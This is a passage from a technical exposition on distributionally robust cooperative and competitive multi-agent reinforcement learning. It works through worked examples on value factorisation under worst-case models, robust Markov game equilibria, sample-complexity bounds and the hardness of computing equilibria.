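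$$\tfrac13v_2+\tfrac23v_3=0.8,\qquad \tfrac23v_2+\tfrac13v_3=0.6,$$

which gives $v_2=0.4$ and $v_3=1.0$. These are exactly the values of (1,2) and (2,1) under $P_1$, so $P_1$ must send (1,2) to $s_2$ and (2,1) to $s_3$. The other two joint actions lead to states that pay 0.7 per step.

Qu and colleagues also say they omit a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 9, so the full robust values of (1,1) and (2,1) would be 6.3 and 5.4. Neither the slip about zero reward nor the missing factor affects the comparison between joint actions.

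### The agents' separate choices

Under each model the joint values are additive, and Qu and colleagues split them as follows:

| | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 1, action 2 | Agent 2, action 1 | Agent 2, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual value under $P_1$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Individual value under $P_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the agents knew the true model, they could choose the best joint action by each acting greedily on these scores. Under $P_1$ their greedy actions form (2,1), which has value 1.0, and under $P_2$ they form (1,2), which has value 0.8.

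Under the per-agent definition, each agent compares its own entries in the last row. Agent 1 prefers action 2, because 0.1 is more than 0. Agent 2 prefers action 1, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Together they take (2,1), which is worth only 0.6 if $P_2$ is true, so their guarantee is a seventh lower than the best one. A team that didn't consider $P_2$ would also choose (2,1), so using per-agent worst cases didn't improve their choice.

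The choice of (2,1) is wrong only by the worst-case standard. A team that thought the two models equally likely would also prefer it, since it averages 0.8 and the safe joint actions give 0.7. But the agents in the example did not weigh probabilities, and a designer who asked for the highest guarantee would not get it from their choice.

### Pessimism about the safe joint actions

The sum of the agents' separate minima can never exceed the robust joint value, but it can fall short by different amounts for different joint actions:

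| Joint action | Worst model for agent 1 | Worst model for agent 2 | Sum of the minima | Robust joint value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| (1,2) | $P_1$ | $P_1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (2,1) | $P_2$ | $P_2$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (2,2) | $P_2$ | $P_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At (2,1), changing from $P_1$ to $P_2$ lowers both agents' scores by 0.2. Both minima occur under $P_2$, so their sum is the team's worst-case score. At (1,1), the same change raises agent 1's score by 0.2 and lowers agent 2's by 0.2, so the team gets 0.7 under either model. But agent 1's minimum occurs under $P_1$ and agent 2's under $P_2$, so the minima add up to a total that neither model produces.

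The per-agent definition understates the worst case of the two riskless joint actions, because the two agents' scores move in opposite directions under them, but it gives the correct worst case for the two risky ones. Understating all four by 0.2 would not have changed the ranking.

A calculation from the paper's numbers shows that no additive split could have made the error the same for every joint action. The sum of the minima adds one number for agent 1's action to one for agent 2's, so its values at (1,1) and (2,2) have the same total as its values at (1,2) and (2,1). The robust joint values total 1.4 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second. Under any split, the gaps between the robust joint values and the sums of the minima therefore total 0.4 more for the first pair than for the second.

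The robust values are therefore not additive, even though the values under each model are. They are not monotone either, because in the worst case agent 1 does better by taking the same action as agent 2. Under either model alone, each agent has a best action whatever the other does. Taking the lower value for each joint action means the agents now need to match, like the robots carrying the beam.

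### How the split decides the choice

If the individual values are learned shares of a team reward, the agents' choice also depends on how training divides that reward, as it did for robot A's gates. Under $P_1$, any additive split must score agent 1's action 2 exactly 0.3 higher than its action 1, but it can shift both scores by any constant.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, prove that this freedom remains after training. They study an algorithm that fits a sum of individual values to the joint targets $y$ by least squares, using data from agents that explore independently. For $n$ agents in a single state, their solution reduces to

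$$Q_i(a_i)=\mathbb E[y\mid a_i]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb E[y]+w_i,\qquad \sum_iw_i=0.$$

The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they did in the data. The second subtracts most of the overall average, so that the agents' scores do not count it several times. The numbers $w_i$ can take any values that sum to zero. Under a single model, they do not change how agent $i$ ranks its actions, because $w_i$ is the same for all of them. But the per-agent worst case compares scores from different models, and $w_i$ can differ between models.

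Suppose we add 0.2 to agent 1's scores under $P_2$ in Example 1 and subtract 0.2 from agent 2's, leaving the scores under $P_1$ unchanged. Under $P_2$, the scores for actions 1 and 2 are now 0.4 and 0.3 for agent 1, and 0.3 and 0.4 for agent 2. The minima are 0 and 0.3 for agent 1, and 0.3 and 0.4 for agent 2, so both choose action 2, and (2,2) is optimal. With the opposite shift, the scores under $P_2$ are 0 and −0.1 for agent 1, and 0.7 and 0.8 for agent 2. The minima are then 0 and −0.1 for agent 1, and 0.7 and 0.4 for agent 2, so both choose action 1, and (1,1) is also optimal.

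| Shift towards agent 1 under $P_2$ | Sum at (1,1) | Sum at (1,2) | Sum at (2,1) | Sum at (2,2) | Agents' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | (1,1) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | (2,1) |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | (2,2) |

This table and the following results are calculations from the paper's numbers, not published findings. The agents choose (2,1) for any shift between −0.1 and 0.1, (1,1) for any lower shift and (2,2) for any higher shift. This covers every exact additive split, because if the scores under $P_1$ are shifted as well, the choice depends only on the difference between the two shifts.

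The shifts of 0.2 work because they make each agent's share at one safe joint action the same under both models. After the upward shift, the shares at (2,2) are 0.3 for agent 1 and 0.4 for agent 2, so the gap there disappears. The gap at (1,1) grows to 0.4, and no shift removes both gaps.

More generally, whenever the joint values are additive under every model, some choice of constants makes the per-agent rule pick correctly in a given state. The constants can be chosen so that, at a joint action with the highest robust value, every agent's score under each model is an equal share of the joint value. The same model is then worst for every agent, so the sum of their minima equals the robust value. For any other joint action, the sum of the minima is at most that action's robust value, so it can't be higher. But the designer must already know the best joint action to choose these constants.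 The repair that Qu and colleagues propose also uses that joint action, but it takes every agent's scores from the model that is worst for the team there.

The split that Qu and colleagues picked is equivalent to the most natural one, so the example doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of split. If all the $w_i$ are zero and the agents explored both actions equally often, the formula gives agent 1 scores for actions 1 and 2 of 0.2 and 0.5 under $P_1$, and 0.4 and 0.3 under $P_2$. Agent 2's scores are 0.5 and 0.2 under $P_1$, and 0.3 and 0.4 under $P_2$. The minima are 0.2 and 0.3 for agent 1, and 0.3 and 0.2 for agent 2, so the agents choose (2,1) again.

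Even with the $w_i$ set to zero, the choice depends on how the agents explored during training as well as on the environment. If both agents had taken action 2 in nine tenths of the training data under each model, the minima would be 0.08 and 0.34 for agent 1, and 0.26 and 0.32 for agent 2, so the team would choose (2,2). If both had taken action 1 that often instead, the team would choose (1,1). The models, rewards and joint values are the same in all these cases.

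### When the values are the agents' own rewards

We cannot adjust the constants if each agent has its own reward. Suppose two robots earn the amounts in the table of individual values, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are two kinds of weather. Moving 0.2 from one robot to the other would misstate what both earn. The robots still choose (2,1), which guarantees an owner who collects all the earnings a total of 0.6, although 0.7 was possible.

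The choice makes sense if two owners keep their earnings separate. It guarantees 0.1 to the first and 0.5 to the second, and no other joint action guarantees either of them more. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective, with each agent maximising its own worst case.

The weather story needs a different environment from the one in Example 1, where (1,1) leads to the same final state under both models. If that state gave each agent its own fixed reward, each agent would earn the same from (1,1) under both models, and the gap there would be zero. But agent 1 scores 0 from (1,1) under one model and 0.2 under the other. The scores in Example 1 can therefore only be a split of the team's reward, and its safe joint actions look risky only because the split changes. For the scores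 to be real earnings, the weather would have to affect what each robot earns from (1,1), for instance by leading to different final states.

### The two models that a rectangular set would add

The set $\{P_1,P_2\}$ is not rectangular, although Qu and colleagues assume rectangularity in their theorems. It couples the rows for (1,2) and (2,1), as the faulty gate motors coupled the north and south rows. A rectangular set would also contain the two remaining combinations of rows:

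| Model | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rows unfavourable | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both rows favourable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Adding these models leaves the robust joint values unchanged, and the model with two unfavourable rows now attains all four of them. But neither new model has additive joint values, so the paper's calculation does not apply directly to the larger set. The same difficulty can arise with other numbers. In a problem with a single decision, additivity means that any three of the four joint values determine the fourth. If the adversary can change one value and leave the other three alone, additivity fails under at least one model.

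When rows are coupled, it also matters when the adversary moves. In a 2026 paper on robust games, Wang proves that with rectangular sets the adversary gains nothing by waiting to see the joint action before it picks a row. It can gain in Example 1. Suppose the agents toss a shared coin to choose between (1,2) and (2,1). If the adversary must choose $P_1$ or $P_2$ before the toss, the agents average 0.7 either way. If it can wait for the result, it picks the unfavourable row each time and their average falls to 0.5. Even when the adversary must commit first, no randomised choice guarantees the agents more than 0.7, because every joint action averages exactly 0.7 when $P_1$ has probability 1/4.

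The per-agent rule can also fail with a rectangular set if each agent has its own reward. In the earlier choice between outdoor and indoor work, the guarantees stay the same if the adversary can pick the wind separately for each joint action, so both robots still stay indoors even though the team would do better outdoors.

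## Robust Markov games, where each agent has its own uncertainty set

So far all the agents have searched the same set of models, but agents with separate owners may disagree about that set as well. One contractor may trust the forecast to within 5 percent, while another, who has been misled by forecasts before, allows for an error of 30 percent. The standard model of this situation is a robust Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward and its own uncertainty set. As in the per-agent definition, each agent judges a joint policy by the worst result it could get itself.

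### The game and its equilibria

In a Markov game, every agent sees the state $s$, and agent $i$ receives its own reward $r_i(s,\mathbf a)$ when the agents take joint action $\mathbf a$. Play lasts for $H$ steps. A joint policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each joint action at each step and state. Let $V_i^{\pi,P}(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward from state $s$ if everyone follows $\pi$ and $P$ is the true model. If agent $i$ has uncertainty set $\mathcal P_i$, its robust value is

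$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P_i}V_i^{\pi,P}(s).$$

Shi and colleagues build $\mathcal P_i$ from a ball of radius $\rho_i$ around each row of the nominal model. The agents share the nominal model, but each chooses its own radius. Each agent also has its own adversary, which picks a row independently for every step, state and joint action. Shi and colleagues therefore describe a robust game with $n$ agents as a game with $2n$ players.

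Since the agents may want different things, there is usually no joint policy that all of them like best. The usual goal is an equilibrium. A joint policy in which the agents choose independently is a robust Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)\qquad\text{for every agent } i,\text{ state } s\text{ and alternative policy }\pi_i',$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the behaviour of all the agents except $i$. No agent can raise its own worst case by changing its policy alone.

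A robust coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies the same inequality, but a mediator coordinates the agents by drawing a joint action at random and privately recommending to each agent its part. No agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. A robust correlated equilibrium also requires that no agent can gain by changing its action after hearing its recommendation. In an $\varepsilon$-robust equilibrium of any of these kinds, an agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

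Aghassi and Bertsimas studied one-shot games with uncertain payoffs in 2006. Wang recounts that Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall extended the approach in 2011 to games that continue over time and proved that equilibria exist. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues formulated robust multi-agent learning as a robust Markov game and proposed a learning algorithm that converges under certain conditions. In 2024 Shi and colleagues bounded the number of samples an algorithm needs to find each of the three kinds of equilibrium.

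The motivating example for the robust version is a game between a fisherman and a law enforcer, in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. The environment depends on one parameter, which is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The ordinary Nash equilibrium computed for the first city ends with a revoked licence, and the one computed for the second ends with no punishment at all. In this example, the robust equilibrium is the same in both cities.

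### A shared reward with two levels of caution

Suppose two agents each choose plan A or plan B and receive the same reward. If both choose A, each receives 0.5 immediately. If both choose B, the next state gives each agent a reward of 0.9, or 0 if the plan fails. If they choose different plans, both receive 0. Both agents use contamination sets around a nominal model in which plan B never fails, but Agent 1 uses level 0.1 and Agent 2 uses level 0.5.

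Because the worst state is worth 0, contamination multiplies the value of (B,B) by one minus the contamination level. Without discounting, Agent 1 values (B,B) at $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and Agent 2 values it at $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. These values, and those derived from them below, are calculations from the standard formula, not published findings.

| Joint action | Agent 1's robust value | Agent 2's robust value |
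|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (B,B) | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| different plans | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 wants (B,B) and Agent 2 wants (A,A), even though both receive the same team reward. They disagree because their uncertainty sets differ. If both used the same set, their robust values would be identical.

The two agents disagree as a patient and an impatient partner would, because contamination affects choices as a smaller discount factor would, and plan A gives an immediate reward while plan B gives a later one. An agent prefers plan B if its contamination level is below 4/9, so any two levels on opposite sides of 4/9 lead to the same conflict. Total-variation balls with radii 0.1 and 0.5 would give the same table, because plan B has only one nominal outcome.

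Both (A,A) and (B,B) are robust Nash equilibria, since an agent that switches plans alone gets nothing. In a third equilibrium, Agent 1 chooses B with probability 0.53 and Agent 2 chooses B with probability 0.38. They choose different plans about half the time, and their robust values fall to 0.31 and 0.24. A mediator could offer a better compromise by tossing a fair coin to recommend either (A,A) or (B,B). This is a robust coarse correlated equilibrium worth 0.655 to Agent 1 and 0.475 to Agent 2.

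### Do agent-wise sets cause the same inconsistency?

Qu and colleagues give a counterexample with a single shared set, then claim that similar inconsistencies arise with the agent-wise sets of Shi and colleagues "for essentially the same reason". We can test this claim using the two plans.

Suppose the agents must act without a mediator, and each scores a plan by the best robust value it could lead to. Agent 1 scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.81, so it chooses B. Agent 2 scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.45, so it chooses A. Because they choose different plans, they earn nothing, whatever the true model is. In the earlier counterexample, the agents' mistake lost them only a seventh of the best guarantee.

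The claim is therefore correct, but the reason is only partly the same as in the earlier example. In both examples, the agents compare scores that come from different models. In the earlier one, this happened because the agents had different shares of the reward, although they searched the same set. Giving each agent a copy of the team's reward would have solved the problem. In the example with two plans, the agents already have the same reward, but their sets differ. A designer who wants the per-agent and joint definitions to agree because the scores come from the same model has to give the agents both the same reward and the same set.

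Different uncertainty sets also leave the joint worst case undefined. DrIGM requires the agents' separate choices to form a joint action with the highest robust joint value, but that value depends on which set the team uses. The target is (B,B) with level 0.1 and (A,A) with level 0.5, and the agents' choices match neither. Qu and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by assuming one global set.

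For a team with a single reward, this assumption seems reasonable. The agents face the same environment, so if their uncertainty sets differ, at least one agent is more cautious than another about the same facts, and the designer can choose one level of caution before training. But two contractors who each risk their own money don't have to agree on a level, since only one of them may be able to survive a bad month.

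### Equilibria that are poor for the team

Giving both agents the same uncertainty set does not guarantee that they find the best joint action either. If both use level 0.1, they value (A,A) at 0.5 and (B,B) at 0.81. Yet (A,A) is still a robust Nash equilibrium, even if (B,B) were worth a thousand times as much, because neither agent can do better by changing only its own action.

When all agents share one reward and one uncertainty set, a joint policy with the highest robust value is always an equilibrium, because no change can improve it. An algorithm guaranteed only to return some equilibrium may still return a worse one. The $\varepsilon$ in an $\varepsilon$-robust equilibrium limits only how much one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, so the team might gain more if two agents changed together. At (A,A), neither agent can gain by changing alone, but the team would gain 0.31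 if both changed.

This limits how useful the theory of robust games is to a cooperative team. The results below describe how many samples and how much computing time are needed to find an equilibrium. A team also needs some way to choose among equilibria, such as a central search during training for the highest joint value.

### What the adversary may respond to

Agents in a game often randomise, so an agent may not know what the others will do. Its adversary could respond to the actions all the agents take, or only to the agent's own action, averaging over the others' actions. For total-variation balls, the agent's robust value depends on which of these the adversary responds to.

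In Wang's example from the introduction, a teammate chooses with equal probability between an action that always leads to a bad state worth 0 and one that always leads to a good state worth 1, and the adversary may move up to half of the probability. For two states with these values, the robust backup of a row that leads to the good state with probability $p$ is

$$\max(p-\rho,\,0),$$

because the adversary removes as much of the good probability as it can, and it can't remove more than there is.

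The backups at $p=0$ and $p=1$ therefore average 1/4, while the backup of the averaged row, at $p=1/2$, is 0.

The two values differ because an adversary that responds to the joint action cannot shift its budget from one joint action to another. When the teammate takes the bad action, the outcome is already as bad as it can be, so that half of the budget has no effect. If the adversary can use its full budget against every joint action, averaging over the teammate's actions before or after taking the worst case gives the same result. With $\rho=0.1$ and rows that reach the good state with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, both calculations give 0.5.

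For more than two states, Wang uses a formula that applies the same truncation at every level of value:

$$\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)=u_{\min}+\int_0^{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\max\big(p\{u-u_{\min}>\tau\}-\rho,\;0\big)\,d\tau.$$

Here $u$ lists the values of the next states, and $p\{\cdot\}$ is the probability that the next state's value exceeds the lowest one by more than $\tau$. The truncation makes the backup convex in the row, so averaging the backups gives at least as large a value as backing up the averaged row. The contamination backup has no truncation, so the order of averaging and backing up does not matter.

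The order can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent in Wang's example could instead take a certain reward of 0.2 and end the game. An agent whose adversary responds to the joint action would make the risky choice of relying on the teammate, because it values that choice at 1/4. An agent whose adversary acts on the averaged row would take the 0.2. The two kinds of adversary differ only when actions are random, so if the teammate always took the good action, both agents would value the risky choice at 1/2.

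Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose uncertainty sets of the averaged kind, which they call fictitious. For each state and each of agent $i$'s own actions, they first average the nominal rows over what the other agents do,

$$\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)\,P^0(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}),$$

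and then put a ball of radius $\rho_i$ around the result. (If a mediator correlates the agents' actions, the average uses the others' probabilities given agent $i$'s own action.) The set therefore depends on the policy, and an agent's set moves when its teammates change their behaviour.

Shi, Gai and colleagues justify this order with evidence from behavioural economics that people first average over what others may do and then apply caution to the result. The averaged set also fits an agent that treats its teammates as part of the environment. In Wang's example, the ball around the averaged row includes the row that leads to the bad state for certain. A change in the environment could produce that row, but so could a teammate who stopped taking the good action. An averaged set thus protects against some changes in the teammates' behaviour as well as changes in the environment, but it does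 not distinguish between the two.

For the same radius $\rho$, the averaged set is at least as cautious as the joint-action set. Changing each joint action's row by at most $\rho$ changes the average of the rows by at most $\rho$, so an adversary that changes the average directly can produce any average that an adversary changing the individual rows can. If only the physical model is uncertain, and its errors can differ between joint actions, the joint-action set describes the problem more accurately.

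### How many samples an equilibrium takes

A practical reason to average over teammates' actions is to avoid the table of joint actions. Researchers compare algorithms for robust games by the number of queries each needs to make to a generative model, a simulator that returns one random next state for any state and joint action. If the number of queries grows with the number of joint actions, it grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem known as the curse of multiagency.

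Shi and colleagues estimate the row of every joint action from a fixed number of samples, then solve the estimated game backwards from the last step. Their method suffers from the curse because it samples every joint action. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the curse by using contamination sets, and Shi, Gai and colleagues do so with their averaged sets. Wang keeps the total-variation ball around every joint action's row and avoids the curse by changing the algorithm.

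In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is agent $i$'s number of actions, and $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest radius or the contamination level. The last column is calculated for twenty agents with two actions each, $H=10$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Source | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Samples, up to constants and logarithms | Samples per state in the example |
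|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | total variation, each joint action | all three kinds | $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 210 billion |
| Jiao and Li | contamination, one level for all agents | coarse correlated | $SH^3D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 8 million |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | total variation, averaged over teammates | coarse correlated | $SH^6D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 800 billion |
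| Wang | total variation, each joint action | coarse correlated | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | 32 billion |

The last column gives only a rough comparison, since it leaves out constants, and an algorithm may need far fewer samples than its bound. Still, avoiding the curse does not guarantee a smaller bound. In this example, the bound for the averaged sets is almost four times as large as that of Shi and colleagues. With the same horizon, radius and accuracy, it is the smaller of the two only when there are at least 23 agents. The two bounds also apply to different uncertainty sets, so a designer would not get the same protection from both.

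In the example, Wang's bound is smaller than that of Shi and colleagues, but it grows quickly as the radius shrinks. With $\rho=0.1$ instead of 0.5, $D$ rises from 2 to 10, and Wang's bound is smaller only for teams of at least 25.

The number $D$ appears in every row because planning for the worst case shortens the effective horizon. Each robust backup multiplies the differences between future values by $1-\rho$, so events far in the future hardly affect the choice. Shi and colleagues find that, for this reason, learning a robust equilibrium can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one when the radius is larger than about $1/H$.

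Contamination gives by far the lowest number because its backup is linear in the row, so a single simulated next state provides an unbiased estimate, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Under total variation, an estimate from a single sample can be biased. Suppose a row leads to the good and bad states with equal probability, again with $\rho=1/2$. One sample makes the row appear to lead always to the good state or always to the bad state. The estimated backup is then 1/2 or 0, which averages to 1/4, while the true backup is 0.

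Wang reduces this bias by sampling next states in batches. At each state, the players repeatedly draw a joint action from their current strategies, and the simulator returns $n$ next states for that joint action only. Each player computes its own robust backup from the shared batch and adjusts the probability of the action it took. The bias is at most the range of next-state values divided by $2\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of states. In the example with equal probabilities, it falls from 0.25 with one sample to 0.09 with four and 0.02 with a hundred. The algorithm never builds a table of joint transitions, but the batches are one reason its bound contains the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$.

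It is unclear how much better an algorithm could do. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows only with the largest individual number of actions, under a sampling scheme that takes the same number of samples from every row. Jiao and Li prove a lower bound of the same form for contamination sets, and it matches their algorithm when the number of agents is fixed. An earlier result by Ma and colleagues in 2023 also avoided the product of the $A_i$ but, as Jiao and Li point out, only for small uncertainty levels. Its better bound needs a level of at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, which is 0.00001 for 100 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and a level that small provides hardly any robustness.

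Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extend the averaged sets to problems with too many states to list. Each agent describes its situation with $d$ features, and the number of samples grows as $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$, regardless of the number of states. The gain depends on $d$ being small. If each state-action pair needs its own feature, $d$ equals $SA_*$, and the bound grows with the cube of the number of states.

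Except for the result of Ma and colleagues, the bounds above assume a simulator that the agents can query at will. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, show that learning from experience alone can be much harder. A total-variation adversary may send the agents to states that they never visit under the nominal model, so they have no data about the states that determine their worst case. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which the agents' total shortfall from a robust Nash equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever algorithm they use. If the environment can be altered, Gai and Shi avoid this problem by letting the agents practise in altered versions that lie within the uncertainty set.

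### How hard equilibria are to compute

Having enough samples doesn't mean that an equilibrium is easy to compute. In ordinary two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins whatever the other loses, a fast algorithm can find Nash equilibria. Robustness can remove this advantage because, as Shi and colleagues observe, a zero-sum game generally stops being zero-sum once each player considers its own worst case.

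Suppose two players can agree to a draw, worth 0 to both, or toss a fair coin for a prize, worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. For each option, each player considers all distributions over win, draw and loss within total-variation distance 0.25 of the nominal one. In each player's worst case, the probability of winning the toss falls to 0.25, so the toss is worth −0.5 to both. The draw is worth −0.25 to both, because in each player's worst case it becomes a loss with probability 0.25. The players have opposite interests in every model, but each prefers the draw under its own worst case.

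With contamination at a common level of 0.25, the toss and the draw are both worth −0.25 to each player, so neither has a reason to prefer one over the other. Such contamination lowers a player's value by the same amount for every joint action and shrinks both players' future rewards equally, so their interests remain opposed. This is consistent with Jiao and Li's extension of their bound to robust Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games.

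McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for general rectangular sets, so a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to find Nash equilibria in arbitrary two-player games, which nobody knows how to do. The result holds even for a zero-sum game with one state and one step if the rewards are uncertain. It also holds with two states and two steps if only the transitions are uncertain.

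The proof encodes an arbitrary game in the players' uncertainty sets. In a simple version of the construction, take any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and define a new game in which both players' nominal rewards are always 0. For each joint action, choose each player's uncertainty set so that its worst case is a loss of 1 minus that player's payoff in the original game. The player's robust payoff is then its original payoff minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every payoff does not change the players' preferences, so the new game's robust equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game.

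McMahan and colleagues also identify a class of zero-sum games with uncertain rewards that a fast algorithm can solve. They show that being robust to uncertain rewards is equivalent to playing the nominal game with a penalty on the strategies. If each player's penalty splits into a part that depends on its own strategy and a part that depends on its opponent's, the player can ignore the second part when choosing a strategy, and the game becomes zero-sum again. For some common uncertainty sets, the penalty is proportional to a norm of the player's own strategy. With the Euclidean norm, the penalty is about 30 percent lower for a player that mixes two actions equally than for one that always takes the same action, which gives robust players a reason to randomise.

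Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute. Linear programming finds one in time polynomial in the size of the joint payoff table, and Wang's algorithm can avoid building that table.

The construction of McMahan and colleagues also works for a shared nominal reward, although they do not state this case. Suppose two robots share a nominal reward of 1 whichever gates they choose. Robot A fears that they will earn nothing if they use the same gate, and robot B fears the same if they use different gates. A then wants to avoid B while B wants to follow A, so no pair of fixed choices is a robust equilibrium. In the only robust Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, and each has a robust value of 1/2.

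If each agent has its own uncertainty set, the agents' worst-case payoffs for a joint action can differ and take any values between 0 and 1. Computing a robust Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard even when the agents have a common reward. If they also shared a single rectangular uncertainty set, one model would be worst for every joint action, and in a one-step problem a designer could find the best joint action by looking for the highest worst-case payoff in a table.

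## Defining individual values at the team's worst case

Agents that take their scores from different models may make incompatible choices, as the example with two models showed. An obvious remedy is to have them all use the same model, one that is bad for the team. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Value Factorization*, the conference version of the paper that contains the example, and claim that it leads the agents to a joint action with the highest guarantee. The two-model example refutes this claim as stated. A more careful choice of model repairs the proof, but the repaired rule relies on joint values that the usual methods cannot always split among the agents.

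### One model for every agent

DrIGM, the robust version of IGM, is a condition on individual values $Q_i^{\text{rob}}$. They satisfy it at joint history $\mathbf h$ if

$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1^{\text{rob}}(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_N}Q_N^{\text{rob}}(h_N,a_N)\Big)\subseteq\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a).$$

This condition is the same as IGM, except that the right-hand side uses the robust joint value instead of the ordinary one. The agents' separate greedy actions must form a robustly optimal joint action, which is one with the highest robust joint value.

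As with IGM, such scores exist for any single joint history, but a learning algorithm needs a rule that produces them from quantities it can estimate.

The rule of Qu and colleagues starts with a robustly optimal joint action $\mathbf a^J$. Among the models in the uncertainty set, it takes one under which $\mathbf a^J$ is worth least, and every agent reads all its scores from that model:

$$Q_i^{\text{rob}}(h_i,a_i)=Q_i^{\hat P}(h_i,a_i),\qquad \hat P\in\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P}Q_{\text{tot}}^{P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a^J).$$

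Theorem 1 of the paper states that if every model in the set has individual values that satisfy IGM at $\mathbf h$, then the scores read from $\hat P$ satisfy DrIGM at $\mathbf h$.

### The unsupported step in the proof

The proof is a chain of four relations. Write $P^{\text w}(\mathbf a)$ for a model that is worst for joint action $\mathbf a$ at $\mathbf h$, so that $\hat P$ is $P^{\text w}(\mathbf a^J)$. Then

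$$\begin{aligned}
\Big(\arg\max_{a_i}Q_i^{\text{rob}}(h_i,a_i)\Big)_{i=1}^N
&=\Big(\arg\max_{a_i}Q_i^{\hat P}(h_i,a_i)\Big)_{i=1}^N &&(1)\\
&\subseteq\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}^{\hat P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a) &&(2)\\
&\subseteq\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}^{P^{\text w}(\mathbf a)}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a) &&(3)\\
&=\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a). &&(4)
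\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 substitutes the definition of the scores. Line 2 uses the assumption that the scores satisfy IGM under $\hat P$. Line 4 holds because a joint action's robust value is defined as its value under its own worst model.

The left side of line 3 compares all the joint actions under one fixed model. The right side compares them when the adversary picks a new model for each joint action. Line 3 implies that whatever is best in the first comparison is also best in the second, but no reason is given for this.

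What actually follows from the definitions is weaker. Since $\hat P$ belongs to the uncertainty set,

$$Q_{\text{tot}}^{\hat P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\quad\text{for every }\mathbf a,$$

with equality at $\mathbf a^J$. So $\hat P$ gives the correct worst-case value for $\mathbf a^J$ and may give too high a value for anything else. Nothing stops another joint action from overtaking $\mathbf a^J$.

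### Testing the rule on the two models

In Example 1, the robustly optimal joint actions are (1,1) and (2,2). Each is worth 0.7 under both $P_1$ and $P_2$, so both models count as worst for them, and the rule allows either as $\hat P$. The following outcomes are calculations from the paper's numbers:

| Source of agent 1's scores | Source of agent 2's scores | Joint action | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
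| $P_1$ | $P_1$ | (2,1) | 0.6 |
| $P_2$ | $P_2$ | (1,2) | 0.4 |
| $P_2$ | $P_1$ | (1,1) | 0.7 |
| $P_1$ | $P_2$ | (2,2) | 0.7 |

The first two rows follow the rule, and neither gives a robustly optimal joint action. Taking both agents' scores from $P_2$ is even worse than using per-agent worst cases, which guarantee 0.6. How the joint values are split does not change the result, because (2,1) is the only best joint action under $P_1$, so any scores that satisfy IGM there must select it. The same is true of (1,2) under $P_2$.

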